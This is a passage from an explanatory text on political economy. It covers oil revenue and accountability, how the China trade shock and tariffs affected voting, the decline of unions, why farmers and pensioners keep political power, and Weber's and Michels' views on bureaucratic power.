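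Sitting mayors won about 30 percent of elections. In towns that had collected little tax in 2000, a large increase in royalties (one standard deviation) raised the mayor's chance of reelection by about 6.5 percentage points. Mayors there hired more people and spent more on administration and campaigns. In towns that had collected more tax, royalties made no clear difference.

Bhavnani and colleagues use tax collection as a sign of strong institutions, such as courts and auditors that can stop a mayor from misusing money. But higher tax collection could also mean that more residents paid local taxes and therefore watched the mayor more closely. The researchers found a similar pattern in towns with more citizen councils overseeing public services, though they could count those councils only after the oil money had begun to arrive.

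Guyana began producing oil in late 2019 and soon had one of the world's fastest-growing economies. Its democracy has weakened, but Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude from interviews and political data that oil was not the cause. They blame deep ethnic divisions and an electoral system that gives the winner nearly all the power, both of which predate the oil. But Guyana has had oil money for only a few years, and Andersen and Ross found that oil's effects build up over time.

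### Do taxes make people demand more?

Experiments can test the first step of the theory more directly. For *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Paler studied 1,863 people in Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java. She encouraged some to think of the local budget as their own tax money and others to think of it as a windfall from outside. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and act against the local leader, but the difference narrowed when participants also learned how the government spent the money. People may care about wasted oil money too but know less about it. Andersen and Ross note that many rulers used national oil companies to keep their dealings secret.

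In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo where few residents had ever paid a formal tax. In 2016 the provincial government sent tax collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighborhoods. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. The share of residents who attended a public meeting with officials or submitted an evaluation of the government rose by about 5 percentage points, or nearly a third.

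Nearly nine out of ten owners in the taxed neighborhoods still paid nothing, so payment alone probably doesn't explain the increase. A visit from a tax collector may have persuaded people that the government was capable enough to be worth talking to. Residents had no power to make officials act on what they said.

The economist Luis Martínez compared how Colombian towns used two kinds of revenue. Property taxes rose when officials updated old land values, and oil royalties rose with the world price. Extra tax money improved schools, health care and water supplies more than the same amount of royalties did, and higher royalties led to more misconduct cases against mayors. Voters who pay a tax may insist on getting something for it. But property taxes are also steadier than royalties, so a competent mayor might find them easier to spend well.

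### Norway and Alaska

Norway had elected parliaments and nearly universal voting rights for more than half a century before it found a large oil field in 1969, and it also had a capable civil service. According to Bhavnani and colleagues, the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argues that these institutions helped Norway correct mistakes and limit the scramble for oil money. Norway was already fairly rich, so the government had no urgent need for new revenue.

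Norway's government puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule adopted in 2001, it should normally spend only the fund's expected return, which it now estimates at 3 percent a year. Norwegians still pay high taxes. Parliament could change the rule at any time, but parties that broke it carelessly would have to answer to voters who pay for most of the budget.

Alaska came much closer to funding its government without taxing its residents. It found its largest oil field in 1968, abolished its income tax in 1980, and has no state sales tax. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from an oil fund. Alaskans have defended the dividend fiercely, although rentier theory might lead us to expect passive citizens. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the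 dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising larger payments.

A dividend gives each resident a clear reason to watch the fund, much as a tax would. It gives them less reason to care about the rest of the budget, and Alaskans have repeatedly argued over whether to cut schools and other services to protect the dividend. They could defend the payment because they already had elections and courts. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend was not guaranteed and that lawmakers had to approve it each year.

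### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar relied on merchants for much of their revenue and had to listen to them. Jill Crystal argues in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that the merchants later gave up most of their political role in return for a share of the oil wealth. Many merchant families became very rich.

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies typically receive free schooling and health care, cheap energy, and often a government job. They have little power to protect these benefits. Qatar held its only national legislative election in 2021, then ended such elections after a referendum in 2024. Kuwait had an unusually independent parliament, but the emir suspended it in 2024. His government has since withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of whom lost the benefits that came with it.

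Saudi Arabia has raised taxes without giving its citizens an elected legislature. It introduced a 5 percent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, when oil revenue fell.

Migrants do most of the private-sector work in the Gulf states, and they make up about nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a worker's right to live in the country has depended on an employer. Qatar made it easier to change jobs in 2020, but migrants across the Gulf still risk deportation if they strike and have almost no chance of becoming citizens.

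Citizens have a reason to keep the state from sharing its oil money with noncitizens. A state with $60 billion a year to share could give $200,000 to each of its 300,000 citizens, but only $20,000 to each person if it included all 3 million residents. Noncitizen workers therefore have less influence than citizens, even though the economy needs their work more and could largely do without the work of citizens.

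### Did the institutions come before the oil?

Norway and Alaska had elections, courts and a free press before they had much oil, while most Gulf rulers received their oil money before anyone could limit how they spent it. The Brazilian towns provide better evidence that this order matters, because they were all in the same democracy and none chose how much it received in royalties. But the towns with stronger institutions may also have had other local advantages.

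Whether oil or democracy came first explains only part of the outcome. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, decades after it began exporting oil, and remained one for about forty years. Its elected leaders later used oil money to weaken the institutions that limited them.

Norway also never depended on oil as much as the Gulf states did. In 1995 fuel exports were worth 13 percent of its economy, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait. Even now, money from the oil fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of Norway's government budget. Most of the rest comes from taxes, so Norway's politicians still depend on the work of the people who elect them.

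## What happened to industrial regions and unions when factory jobs went?

Factory workers could stop production together, whereas taxpayers rarely all refuse to pay at once. Thousands of workers often had the same employer in the same town, and their unions could call strikes and mobilize voters. Many industrial regions later lost their factories, and unions lost members in most rich countries.

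### How factories gave workers leverage

In December 1936, members of the new United Automobile Workers union sat down inside General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, and refused to leave. These plants made bodies for many of the company's cars, so a few thousand strikers could stop work far beyond Flint. General Motors built about 50,000 cars that December and fewer than 200 in the first week of February. It recognized the union on February 11.

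Votes also helped the strikers. Unions had just helped elect Michigan's governor, Frank Murphy, who sent the National Guard to keep order but would not use it to remove them.

Factories also made the collective action problem easier to solve. Workers saw each other every day, an organizer could speak to hundreds of them at the gate, and everyone knew who had stayed home during a strike. Unions could then use their membership lists, dues and volunteers in elections. British unions also helped found the Labour Party in 1900.

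Workers' leverage in a strike depended on how long others could manage without them. In the winter of 1973–74, during an oil crisis, British coal miners refused to work overtime. The government ran so short of fuel that it limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over the dispute and lost office. When miners went on strike in 1984, coal still produced most of Britain's electricity, but Margaret Thatcher's government had built up stocks at the power stations. Many miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working. The strike collapsed after a year.

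### The China shock

The United States lost about 4 million factory jobs in seven years around the time China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the economist David Autor said in an interview with Yascha Mounk. He attributes an important part of the loss, but not all, to Chinese imports.

Economists had expected trade with low-wage countries to do only modest damage, because workers who lost their jobs could change industries or move. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested this in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. A zone was more exposed if more of its people worked in industries where Chinese imports were growing fast. Imports could also grow because Americans were buying more, so the three economists used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's growing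 capacity to produce.

For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with a factory job fell by about 0.6 percentage points. By this estimate, Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. The method compares areas more exposed to Chinese imports with less exposed ones, so it misses benefits that reached every area, such as lower prices for shoppers, and can't show whether the country as a whole gained or lost from trade.

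Competition from China affected rich countries differently. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that job losses were especially large in the United States and Britain, where exports to China did not grow much. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer factory jobs because they sold more goods to China. In Japan, areas whose industries faced fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because local firms could buy cheaper parts.

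### Places recovered, but many of their workers did not

A town can replace its lost jobs without hiring the people who lost them. Autor and colleagues checked whether this had happened by using confidential Census Bureau records to track individual American workers' jobs and earnings from 2000 to 2019.

After 2010, places exposed to import competition gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in factories. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, a summary of the study, puts the net increase in employment at 2 percentage points by 2019. Many of the new jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics, and they tended to pay less than factory work. Women, graduates, immigrants and ethnic minorities gained the most.

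Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. The recovery came mostly from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Compared with similar workers elsewhere, former factory workers were more likely to stop working or to take a lower-paid job outside manufacturing. Those without a college degree and those with the lowest initial pay did particularly badly. Former factory workers were also less likely than others to find work in another commuting zone, and the working paper *Places versus People* (2025) describes them as people who "age in place".

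An area could gain jobs while a smaller share of its adults worked if its population grew faster than its number of jobs. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults and 6,000 jobs. It loses 1,000 factory jobs and gains 1,200 in services, so it has 6,200 jobs. If few people leave and newcomers raise the adult population to 11,000, the share with a job falls from 60 to 56 percent.

Workers lost more than income. Autor told Mounk that factory work had given men without a college degree steady hours and long-term prospects, and that nothing comparable existed nearby. He also cited research linking the loss of factory jobs to more deaths among men below retirement age. He doubts that money alone could have made up for this, because people would rather have a job that pays well than a "consolation prize".

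### How declining regions voted

Former factory workers who stayed in their towns could still vote there. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that American areas exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. But areas that shared this economic loss responded differently depending on their racial makeup. Mostly white areas tended to choose more conservative Republicans, while areas where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

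In presidential elections, exposed counties moved toward the Republicans. In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same economists calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and North Carolina would have voted for Hillary Clinton, and she would have won. But the vote in several of these states was so close that many other small changes could also have reversed the result.

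Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found a similar pattern in Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, which Leave won with 51.9 percent of the vote. In *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), they estimated that support for Leave was about 2 percentage points higher in a region with one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports. People in hard-hit regions were more likely to vote Leave even if their own jobs were not at risk, so they seem to have responded to the decline of the whole area.

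These voters helped change British policy on a huge scale, but leaving the European Union did little about competition from China.

### Tariffs that won votes but brought few jobs

Donald Trump made a much more direct appeal to industrial regions. In 2018 and 2019 his government raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1 to 21 percent and promised to bring back manufacturing. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the protected areas gained jobs and whether their voters rewarded him.

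The tariffs produced no clear gain in jobs. The estimated increase in the share of people in work averaged 0.07 percentage points through 2023, or 7 people in every 10,000, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Manufacturing employment did not clearly rise either. Protected industries sold more, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices. They also increased their spending on machinery much more than on wages.

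The tariffs still raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by an average of 0.81 percentage points in the 2020 and 2024 elections, after allowing for how each area had voted before. With the effects of foreign retaliation and farm subsidies included, he gained 1.07 points in areas that the China shock had hit harder than average and 0.46 points elsewhere. The predicted effect on jobs was close to zero in both groups of areas.

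Earlier studies found less benefit for Republicans. Foreign tariffs on American goods seem to have reduced their vote in the 2018 congressional elections, and one study of the 2020 election found that such losses offset most of their gains from protection. Autor and colleagues think their results differ partly because they studied later elections and measured each area's industries in more detail.

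Voters in protected areas do not seem to have believed the tariffs had made them richer, as they were no more likely than others to report a rise in household income. In a national poll in August 2019, 80 percent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60 percent said American consumers had to pay for them. Autor and colleagues conclude that people rewarded Trump for confronting China. That fits the larger gains in places that Chinese competition had damaged, although a national poll can't show why people in those places voted as they did.

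Industrial voters influenced trade policy, partly because many of them lived in closely divided states. They gave politicians a reason to raise tariffs, and President Biden mostly left the tariffs in place. Without the trade war's effect on voters, the Democrat would have won Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024, but Trump would still have narrowly won Pennsylvania and the presidency.

But these voters had much less influence over whether the policy worked. A politician who can win votes with a tariff that brings no jobs has less reason to look for a policy that would create them. When China taxed American crops in return, the government paid farmers more than $23 billion between late 2018 and early 2020, and employment rose in places that received more of the money. Former factory workers had only a small program that mainly paid for retraining.

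### How many workers still belong to unions?

Unions had once given industrial workers a way to make specific demands and to punish politicians who ignored them. Union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, has since fallen in the United States, Britain and Sweden, but from very different levels:

| Country | At or near the peak | Later | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 30% (1955) | 20.1% (1983) | 10.0% |
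| United Kingdom | over 50% (1979) | 32.4% (1995) | 22.4% |
| Sweden | 85% (1993) | 71% (2008) | 66% |

The recent American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). The 1955 figure comes from an article on the history website Bunk, though some other estimates of the peak are closer to a third. The British figures for 1995 and 2025 are from the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026).

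The latest official figure for Sweden comes from Thomas Ljunglöf's report *Collective agreement coverage and the labour market organisations 2025*. It covers a wider age range than earlier figures, so the recent fall in union density is probably smaller than it looks. Kjellberg (2026), who leaves out full-time students with jobs, puts Swedish density at 69 percent in 2024.

Many of the remaining union members work outside industry. Almost half of American union members work for the government, where 32.9 percent of workers belong to a union, compared with 5.9 percent in private companies. In Britain, 65 percent of union members have a degree or other higher education, compared with 54 percent of all employees. A teacher is now much more likely to belong to a union than a worker in a warehouse or restaurant that replaced a factory.

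### Why did unions lose members?

The loss of factories made it harder to organize workers, because service workers are often spread across small workplaces. The Department for Business and Trade reports that 28.1 percent of British employees in workplaces with at least 50 staff belong to a union, compared with 15.2 percent in smaller ones.

The shift away from manufacturing explains only a small part of the decline in the share of American employees who belong to unions. In 1983 a little over a fifth of employees worked in manufacturing, and about 28 percent of those were union members. If manufacturing had shrunk to a tenth of employment while membership rates inside and outside it stayed the same, the overall share would now be about 19 percent. It is 10 percent because membership rates also fell within industries. Some of that fall still came from factory closures, since unionized factories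 shut while new ones opened without unions.

Trade and automation can't explain most of the difference in union density between countries either. American union density had already fallen to about 13 percent by 2000, before China joined the World Trade Organization. Sweden depends more on trade than the United States does, and its factories use more robots per worker. Yet *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries* (Kjellberg 2025) reports that 76 percent of Swedish manufacturing employees still belonged to a union in 2022. In American manufacturing the share is below 10 percent.

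Swedish law has given workers more reason to join unions. Unions run unemployment insurance funds that the state subsidizes, and many workers assume the two memberships go together, although they can join a fund alone. In 2007 a center-right government sharply raised the fees for these funds and ended tax relief on union dues. It also set higher fees for funds whose members had more unemployment, which hurt blue-collar workers most. The share of employees in unions fell from 77 percent in 2006 to 71 percent in 2008, too quickly for industrial change to be the main cause.

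Norwegian unions have no such insurance funds, so they had less to lose from this kind of reform. Union density in Norway has stayed near 50 percent since 2000, while in Sweden it has fallen by 12 percentage points. But Norway has kept a much higher density than the United States without the funds, so they are not the only reason Sweden's density is higher than the American level.

Employers in the Nordic countries also have less reason to fight unions in their own workplaces, because employers' associations usually negotiate with unions for a whole industry. In the United States and Britain, unions generally have to win recognition from one company at a time. *Unlawful* (2019), a report by the Economic Policy Institute, a research group with close ties to unions, found that American employers faced charges of breaking labor law in about two-fifths of union elections in 2016 and 2017, though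 a charge doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

Canada is a closer comparison because its economy is similar to the American one. The two countries had similar union density in the 1950s, but about 30 percent of Canadian employees still belong to a union. Some Canadian provinces have recognized a union once enough workers signed membership cards, while others required a vote, which gives an employer more time to campaign against the union. The economist Susan Johnson found in *Card Check or Mandatory Representation Vote?* (2002) that compulsory votes reduced unions' success rate by about 9 percentage points.

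Law and employer resistance therefore explain more of the gap between the United States and similar countries than factory closures do. In Britain the causes are harder to separate, because the Thatcher government restricted strikes while mines and steelworks were closing.

Membership is also an imperfect measure of what unions can win. Fewer than a tenth of French employees belong to a union, but the state extends collective agreements to almost all of them. In Sweden, these agreements cover 88 percent of employees. American unions represent only 11.2 percent, so workers there have lost much more of their bargaining power as membership has fallen.

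### What stronger unions changed

When American unions were growing, incomes became more equal. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) examines this period using more than 500 opinion surveys, most by Gallup, that asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union.

Union households earned about 10 to 20 percent more than similar households without a union member. The gain was larger for less educated and nonwhite families, who were especially likely to belong to a union from the 1940s through the 1960s. Farber and colleagues estimate that the growth of unions explains over a quarter of the fall in income inequality between 1936 and 1968, and that their decline explains over a tenth of the rise after that. These estimates leave out any effect on other workers' pay, such as raises that employers gave to keep a union out.

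Higher pay for union members doesn't prove that unions made the whole country more equal, so researchers also studied two government decisions that helped unions grow. Congress protected the right to organize in 1935, and during the Second World War a federal board promoted unions in factories with defense contracts. Inequality fell more in states where these policies raised union membership more. War production alone does not seem to have been the cause, because defense work during the Korean War, when the government did not promote unions this way, had no similar effect.

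Unions also affected elections. An American union must represent every worker in the group it bargains for, including those who never joined. "Right-to-work" laws forbid contracts that make nonmembers pay a share of the cost, so workers can get the same raise for free. This is the free-rider problem Olson described, and it leaves unions with less money for campaigns.

James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson measured the political effect of right-to-work laws in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018). They compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 1980 and 2016. The laws reduced the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points and turnout by 2 to 3 points. Fewer working-class people served in state legislatures, and state policy became more conservative. The comparison is good evidence because neighboring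 counties tend to have similar economies, but states that passed these laws often adopted other conservative policies around the same time, which could explain part of the difference.

Winning votes for a party does not guarantee that its politicians will do what poorer voters want. In *Reducing Unequal Representation* (2021), Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller used the opinions of about 223,000 Americans to estimate what richer and poorer people in each congressional district wanted, then compared this with how their representatives voted. Representatives generally responded more to richer constituents, but where unions were relatively strong they responded about equally to both. An increase of one standard deviation in union membership raised representatives' responsiveness to poorer people by 6 to 8 percentage points.

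Districts with strong unions may differ in other ways, though the result held after Becher and Stegmueller accounted for local industry and income. The result also can't show whether unions persuaded representatives or helped elect different ones. Either way, members of Congress from these districts more often voted as poorer constituents wanted, while the tariffs had mainly signaled to industrial voters that a politician was on their side.

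Even weakened unions can sometimes win a specific change in the law. Michigan adopted a right-to-work law in 2012. Unions campaigned against it, and the state repealed it in 2023, after Democrats had won control of the state government. By then only about one in eight of the state's workers belonged to a union.

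## How do farmers and pensioners keep political power?

Many industrial workers lost influence when their factories closed and their unions shrank. Farming has lost an even larger share of jobs in most rich countries, yet governments still spend heavily to support farmers. Most pensioners have stopped working, but politicians who try to cut their pensions often back down.

### How much farmers receive

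Agriculture's share of EU employment fell from 5.2 percent in 2013 to 3.9 percent in 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU farm workforce shrinks as agriculture share falls sharply* (2026). Eurostat's *Performance of the agricultural sector* (2025) puts farming's contribution to the EU economy at 1.2 percent.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimates that 17.4 percent of what EU farms took in during 2023–25 came from government policy, according to FarmingUK's *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (2026). The estimate includes direct payments and the effect of tariffs and other measures on the prices farmers receive.

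| | Farming's share of jobs | Farming's share of GDP | Support as a share of farm receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | about 45% | about 16% | −9.2% |
| European Union | 3.9% | 1.2% | 17.4% |
| Japan | about 3% | about 1% | 32% |
| United States | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.0% |

The American shares of jobs and output come from Western Livestock Journal's *Ag, related industries provide 10.3 percent of employment* (2021) and USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*. Food Industry Network's *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted* gives the OECD's 2022–24 support estimates for Japan and the United States.

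Total support for agriculture reached a record of more than $950 billion in 2025 across the 56 countries covered by OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026). But support has not kept up with production over the longer term. OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025) found that it fell from 20 percent of farm receipts in 2000–02 to 12.6 percent in 2022–24, not counting policies that cost farmers money.

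The EU's Common Agricultural Policy takes about a quarter of the EU budget, down from more than 70 percent in 1980, according to the European Parliament's *Financing of the CAP*. This share overstates farmers' power, because national governments pay for most pensions, hospitals and soldiers from their own budgets. In OECD countries, budget support for agriculture averaged only 0.4 percent of GDP in 2024, according to the OECD's *Agriculture and primary sectors*.

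The support also hasn't stopped people from leaving farming, and much of the money goes to others. The OECD estimates that only a quarter of what governments spend on subsidizing fuel, fertilizer and similar inputs ends up as extra income for farmers. Some of the rest goes to the companies that sell those inputs.

Farming makes up only 1.2 percent of European output, but people would lose far more than that share of what they consume if every European farmer stopped work. Farmers are therefore weaker evidence than pensioners that a group can keep its influence when others no longer need its work. But most would keep farming with less support, so the need for food doesn't explain why they receive so much.

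### Why poor countries tax farmers and rich ones subsidize them

Governments in poor countries have often taken money from farmers. In their review *Political Economy of Public Policies* (2013), Kym Anderson, Gordon Rausser and Johan Swinnen report that most developing countries held farm prices down in the 1960s and 1970s, often by taxing exports, while rich countries raised them. South Korea and Taiwan switched from taxing farmers to protecting them as they grew richer.

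Small groups can keep political power partly because they are cheaper to support. Suppose a government wants to give each farmer $1,000. Each non-farmer has to pay $2,333 if 70 percent of the population farms, but only about $20 if 2 percent does.

Food takes up much more of a poor family's budget than a rich one's, so high prices can cause riots in poor countries. The political scientist Robert Bates argued in *Markets and States in Tropical Africa* (1981) that African governments kept food cheap to satisfy city dwellers, who could threaten them more easily than scattered farmers could. In rich countries, shoppers notice farm prices less. Farmers there also have more reason to ask for help, because their incomes tend to lag behind other people's.

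India still fits the older pattern. In 2023–25, budget payments to Indian farmers were worth 10.7 percent of farm receipts, but farmers lost more than that from other policies that held crop prices down, according to Makhana Mornings' *OECD’s India farm-support estimate looks beyond subsidy spending* (2026).

Argentina fits this pattern less well. Few Argentines work on farms, yet the government has long taxed farm exports because they are an easy source of revenue. In 2008, farmers blocked roads for months and defeated a tax increase, but still had to pay the old rate. A small group can therefore lose out when the government needs its money.

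### How farmers organize

Suppose farmers are 2 percent of the population and everyone else pays $100 a year to support them. There are 49 people paying for each farmer, so each farmer gains $4,900 a year. By Olson's reasoning, farmers will follow farm policy closely, while few of the people paying will go to a meeting to save $100.

Farmers still have a collective action problem, but Olson thought the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farm lobby, had solved it partly by offering members insurance and other business services. Japan's farm cooperatives sold fertilizer, marketed rice and ran a bank. They also rallied their members behind the Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed for most of the time since 1955.

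Unequal electoral districts once helped Prussian landowners defend grain tariffs, and they later gave Japanese farmers extra influence. By 1972, a vote in Japan's most over-represented rural district counted almost five times as much as one in the most crowded urban district. Americans in rural states have a similar advantage in the Senate, where Wyoming's roughly 600,000 people have as many senators as California's 39 million.

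Farm lobbies also present farming as a much larger part of the economy by counting jobs throughout the food industry. The American Farm Bureau Federation acknowledges that farms directly provide less than 2 percent of US jobs, but stresses that nearly one in three jobs is connected to food and agriculture. Those jobs include cooks, truck drivers and shop workers, most of whom would still have work if farm subsidies ended.

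### India's farm laws

In September 2020, India passed three laws that let traders buy crops outside regulated markets, made contract farming easier and relaxed limits on storing food. Many farmers in Punjab and Haryana feared that the government would stop buying their wheat and rice at guaranteed prices. That November they drove to the edge of Delhi and blocked major highways for about a year. In November 2021, a few months before elections in Punjab and Uttar Pradesh, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that he would repeal the laws.

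India has an enormous number of farmers, but a small minority led this protest. A government committee estimated in 2015 that only 6 percent of the country's farmers sold crops to the state at guaranteed prices. Farmers in Punjab and Haryana were much more likely to do so, so they had more to lose. They also had strong unions, and Sikh temples helped feed the protesters.

The protesters blocked a change but did not win the new benefit they also demanded, a law guaranteeing minimum prices. When farmers from Punjab marched on Delhi again in 2024, police stopped them at the Haryana border, about 200 kilometers from the city.

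### The European protests of 2024

European farmers won concessions much faster. In December 2023 the German government announced it would end a fuel tax rebate and a vehicle tax exemption for farmers. Farmers drove thousands of tractors into Berlin, and the government kept the exemption and agreed to phase out the rebate more slowly. The next government restored the full rebate from 2026. In France, where polls found that almost nine in ten people supported the protests, the government dropped a planned tax increase on farm diesel.

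The protesters also complained about low incomes, cheap imports, and the paperwork and environmental rules attached to their payments. In July 2024 the EU loosened some of those rules and exempted small farms from controls and penalties, according to the European Parliament's *The EU Common Agricultural Policy, its reform and future in brief*. These changes cost governments little, whereas higher farm prices would have raised shoppers' food bills.

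Farmers had less success against imports. In January 2026 the EU signed a trade agreement with Mercosur, a group of South American countries that export large amounts of beef. That month the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, offered governments early access to about €45 billion of future EU funds to spend on agriculture. Farm Europe objected in *EU Budget : stop pretending “the CAP is secured” !* (2026) that governments could choose not to use the offer.

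Farmers' protests have not secured the farm budget after 2027. The European Commission proposed reserving at least €293.7 billion for farmers' income support in 2028–34 (*A fairer and better targeted income support for farmers*, 2025). The current seven-year budget provides more than €386 billion for the whole agricultural policy. The proposed amount is about 24 percent lower even before inflation, but the budgets have different structures, which makes direct comparison difficult (Euronews, 2025). In early December 2026, agriculture commissioner Christophe Hansen said that everything was still open to negotiation, according to Newsit's Greek news report *Αγρότες*.

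### American farm aid since 2025

China stopped buying American soybeans for several months in 2025, during a dispute over President Trump's tariffs. In December his administration announced $12 billion in one-time payments to farmers, mostly for growers of crops such as soybeans and corn. The Department of Agriculture was later finalizing an $8 billion "Harvest Fuel Relief Program", according to AgWeb's *A $10.4 Trillion Engine*.

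In July 2025, Congress passed a law that added more than $60 billion over ten years to farm programs and cut food assistance for poor people by about $186 billion. Some 42 million Americans received that assistance, many times the number who worked on farms, but they were less organized and less likely to vote than farmers. Farmers could also argue that the government's own trade policy had reduced their sales.

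### How Social Security made older Americans politically active

Pensioners are too numerous to benefit from Olson's arithmetic as farmers do. If they are 25 percent of the population and everyone else pays $100, each pensioner gains only $300. A pension of $20,000 would cost each non-pensioner $6,667, which people are bound to notice. But most of the people paying expect to receive a pension themselves one day, whereas few expect to become farmers.

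The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the US public pension program, gave older Americans much of their political power. They were among the less politically active age groups in the 1950s but became the most active as their benefits grew. Their pensions gave them more money and free time, and a shared reason to follow politics. Politicians and organizations such as AARP, which represents older Americans, then had a large group to mobilize.

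Campbell's best evidence is that poorer pensioners, who depended more on Social Security, were more likely than richer ones to take action over it, for example by contacting officials. Richer people usually take part in politics more than poorer ones. Older people also wrote more letters to Congress when politicians threatened their benefits. In May 1981 President Reagan proposed large cuts for people who retired early, and eight days later the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing the cuts.

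Older Americans also became healthier and better educated over these decades, which could partly explain why they became more politically active. It doesn't easily explain why poorer pensioners were especially active on Social Security. Campbell also found that people on welfare took part in politics even less than their incomes and education would predict. They had to keep proving they were poor enough to qualify, while pensioners could feel they had earned their benefits.

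But older people were organizing before Social Security paid its first monthly pension. By then, clubs inspired by Francis Townsend, a California doctor, had attracted about 2 million members. The clubs, which began in the 1930s, demanded $200 a month for everyone over 60. Campbell's argument better explains why older people stayed active for decades than why they first organized.

High turnout still helps pensioners keep political power. In the 2024 presidential election, about 75 percent of American citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about 48 percent of those aged 18 to 24.

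### Winter fuel payments and French pensions

In July 2024, a few weeks after Labour won Britain's general election, the government restricted the winter fuel payment to pensioners on certain low-income benefits. The payment was worth £200 or £300 a year per household. About 10 million people stood to lose it, and the government expected to save roughly £1.4 billion a year.

Labour did badly in local elections in May 2025, and the next month the government restored the winter fuel payment to pensioners in England and Wales with incomes of up to £35,000. About three-quarters of pensioners there qualified, and the expected saving from restricting the payment fell to around £450 million. Within weeks, Labour members of Parliament also made the government drop its main cuts to disability benefits, so pressure from within the party may explain the reversal on the winter fuel payment as much as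 pensioners' votes do.

France's suspended pension reform is a weaker example of pensioners' power because it mainly affected people who had not yet retired. In 2023, President Emmanuel Macron's government began raising the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64, despite months of strikes and large protests. It forced the reform through the National Assembly without a final vote.

Protesters had failed to stop the reform, but two years later Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had no majority and needed the small group of Socialist legislators to keep his government in power. To win their support, he offered to suspend the reform until January 2028, after the next presidential election, and parliament approved this in December 2025. The suspension holds the minimum retirement age at 62 years and 9 months for people who would otherwise have faced the next increases.

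The same budget is better evidence about people who were already retired. Lecornu's government proposed freezing pensions in 2026, but parliament rejected the freeze, and basic pensions rose by 0.9 percent in January.

### When governments cut support anyway

Governments often avoid angering current pensioners by cutting benefits for future ones instead. In 1983, the US Congress voted to raise the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67. The first people affected were then about 45, and the full increase applied only to those born in 1960 or later. In 2025, Denmark voted to raise its pension age to 70, starting in 2040.

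Farmers have lost government support too. New Zealand ended almost all its farm subsidies after a financial crisis in 1984, although its economy depended on farming much more than those of most rich countries. Officials expected about a tenth of farmers to go out of business, but only about 1 percent had to sell. In Britain, producer support fell from 18–19 percent of farm receipts in 2017–21 to 12–14 percent in 2022–25, after the country left the EU's agricultural policy. FarmingUK attributes part of the decline to changes in price support, particularly for beef and poultry.

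Both groups depend on taxpayers or shoppers who can afford to support them. Greek pensioners had votes and a strong claim based on past work, but from 2010 their government could no longer borrow enough on its own to pay them. Its foreign lenders demanded that it spend less, and over the following years the government repeatedly cut pensions, some by 40 percent or more.

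## Do officials and experts take power from those they serve?

Farmers and pensioners keep influence even though others pay to support them, but powerful people can lose influence to those who work for them. Kings, voters and members of large organizations often let officials decide for them because the officials have more time and know the work better.

The sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that a ruler facing trained officials, whether a king, a parliament or a whole people, is like an amateur facing experts. He added that officials protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber wrote that when Frederick the Great issued decrees against serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them.

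Weber argued that officials gain power by controlling much of the information their masters would need to overrule them. He pointed out that being needed isn't enough, because slaves, who lacked this control, didn't rule the societies that depended on their work.

### Michels and the workers' parties

Weber's friend Robert Michels made a similar argument about organizations that workers had founded to gain power. In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties* (1911), he describes how Italian farm workers at first kept tight control of their leaders. A representative could negotiate with employers only with a written authorization signed by every member.

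Large unions and parties needed people who understood law and could manage an office, and from 1906 the German Social Democrats ran a school to train them. Members with ordinary jobs could no longer follow what these officials did or easily replace them. The sociologist Robert Michels concluded that organization always leads to rule by a few.

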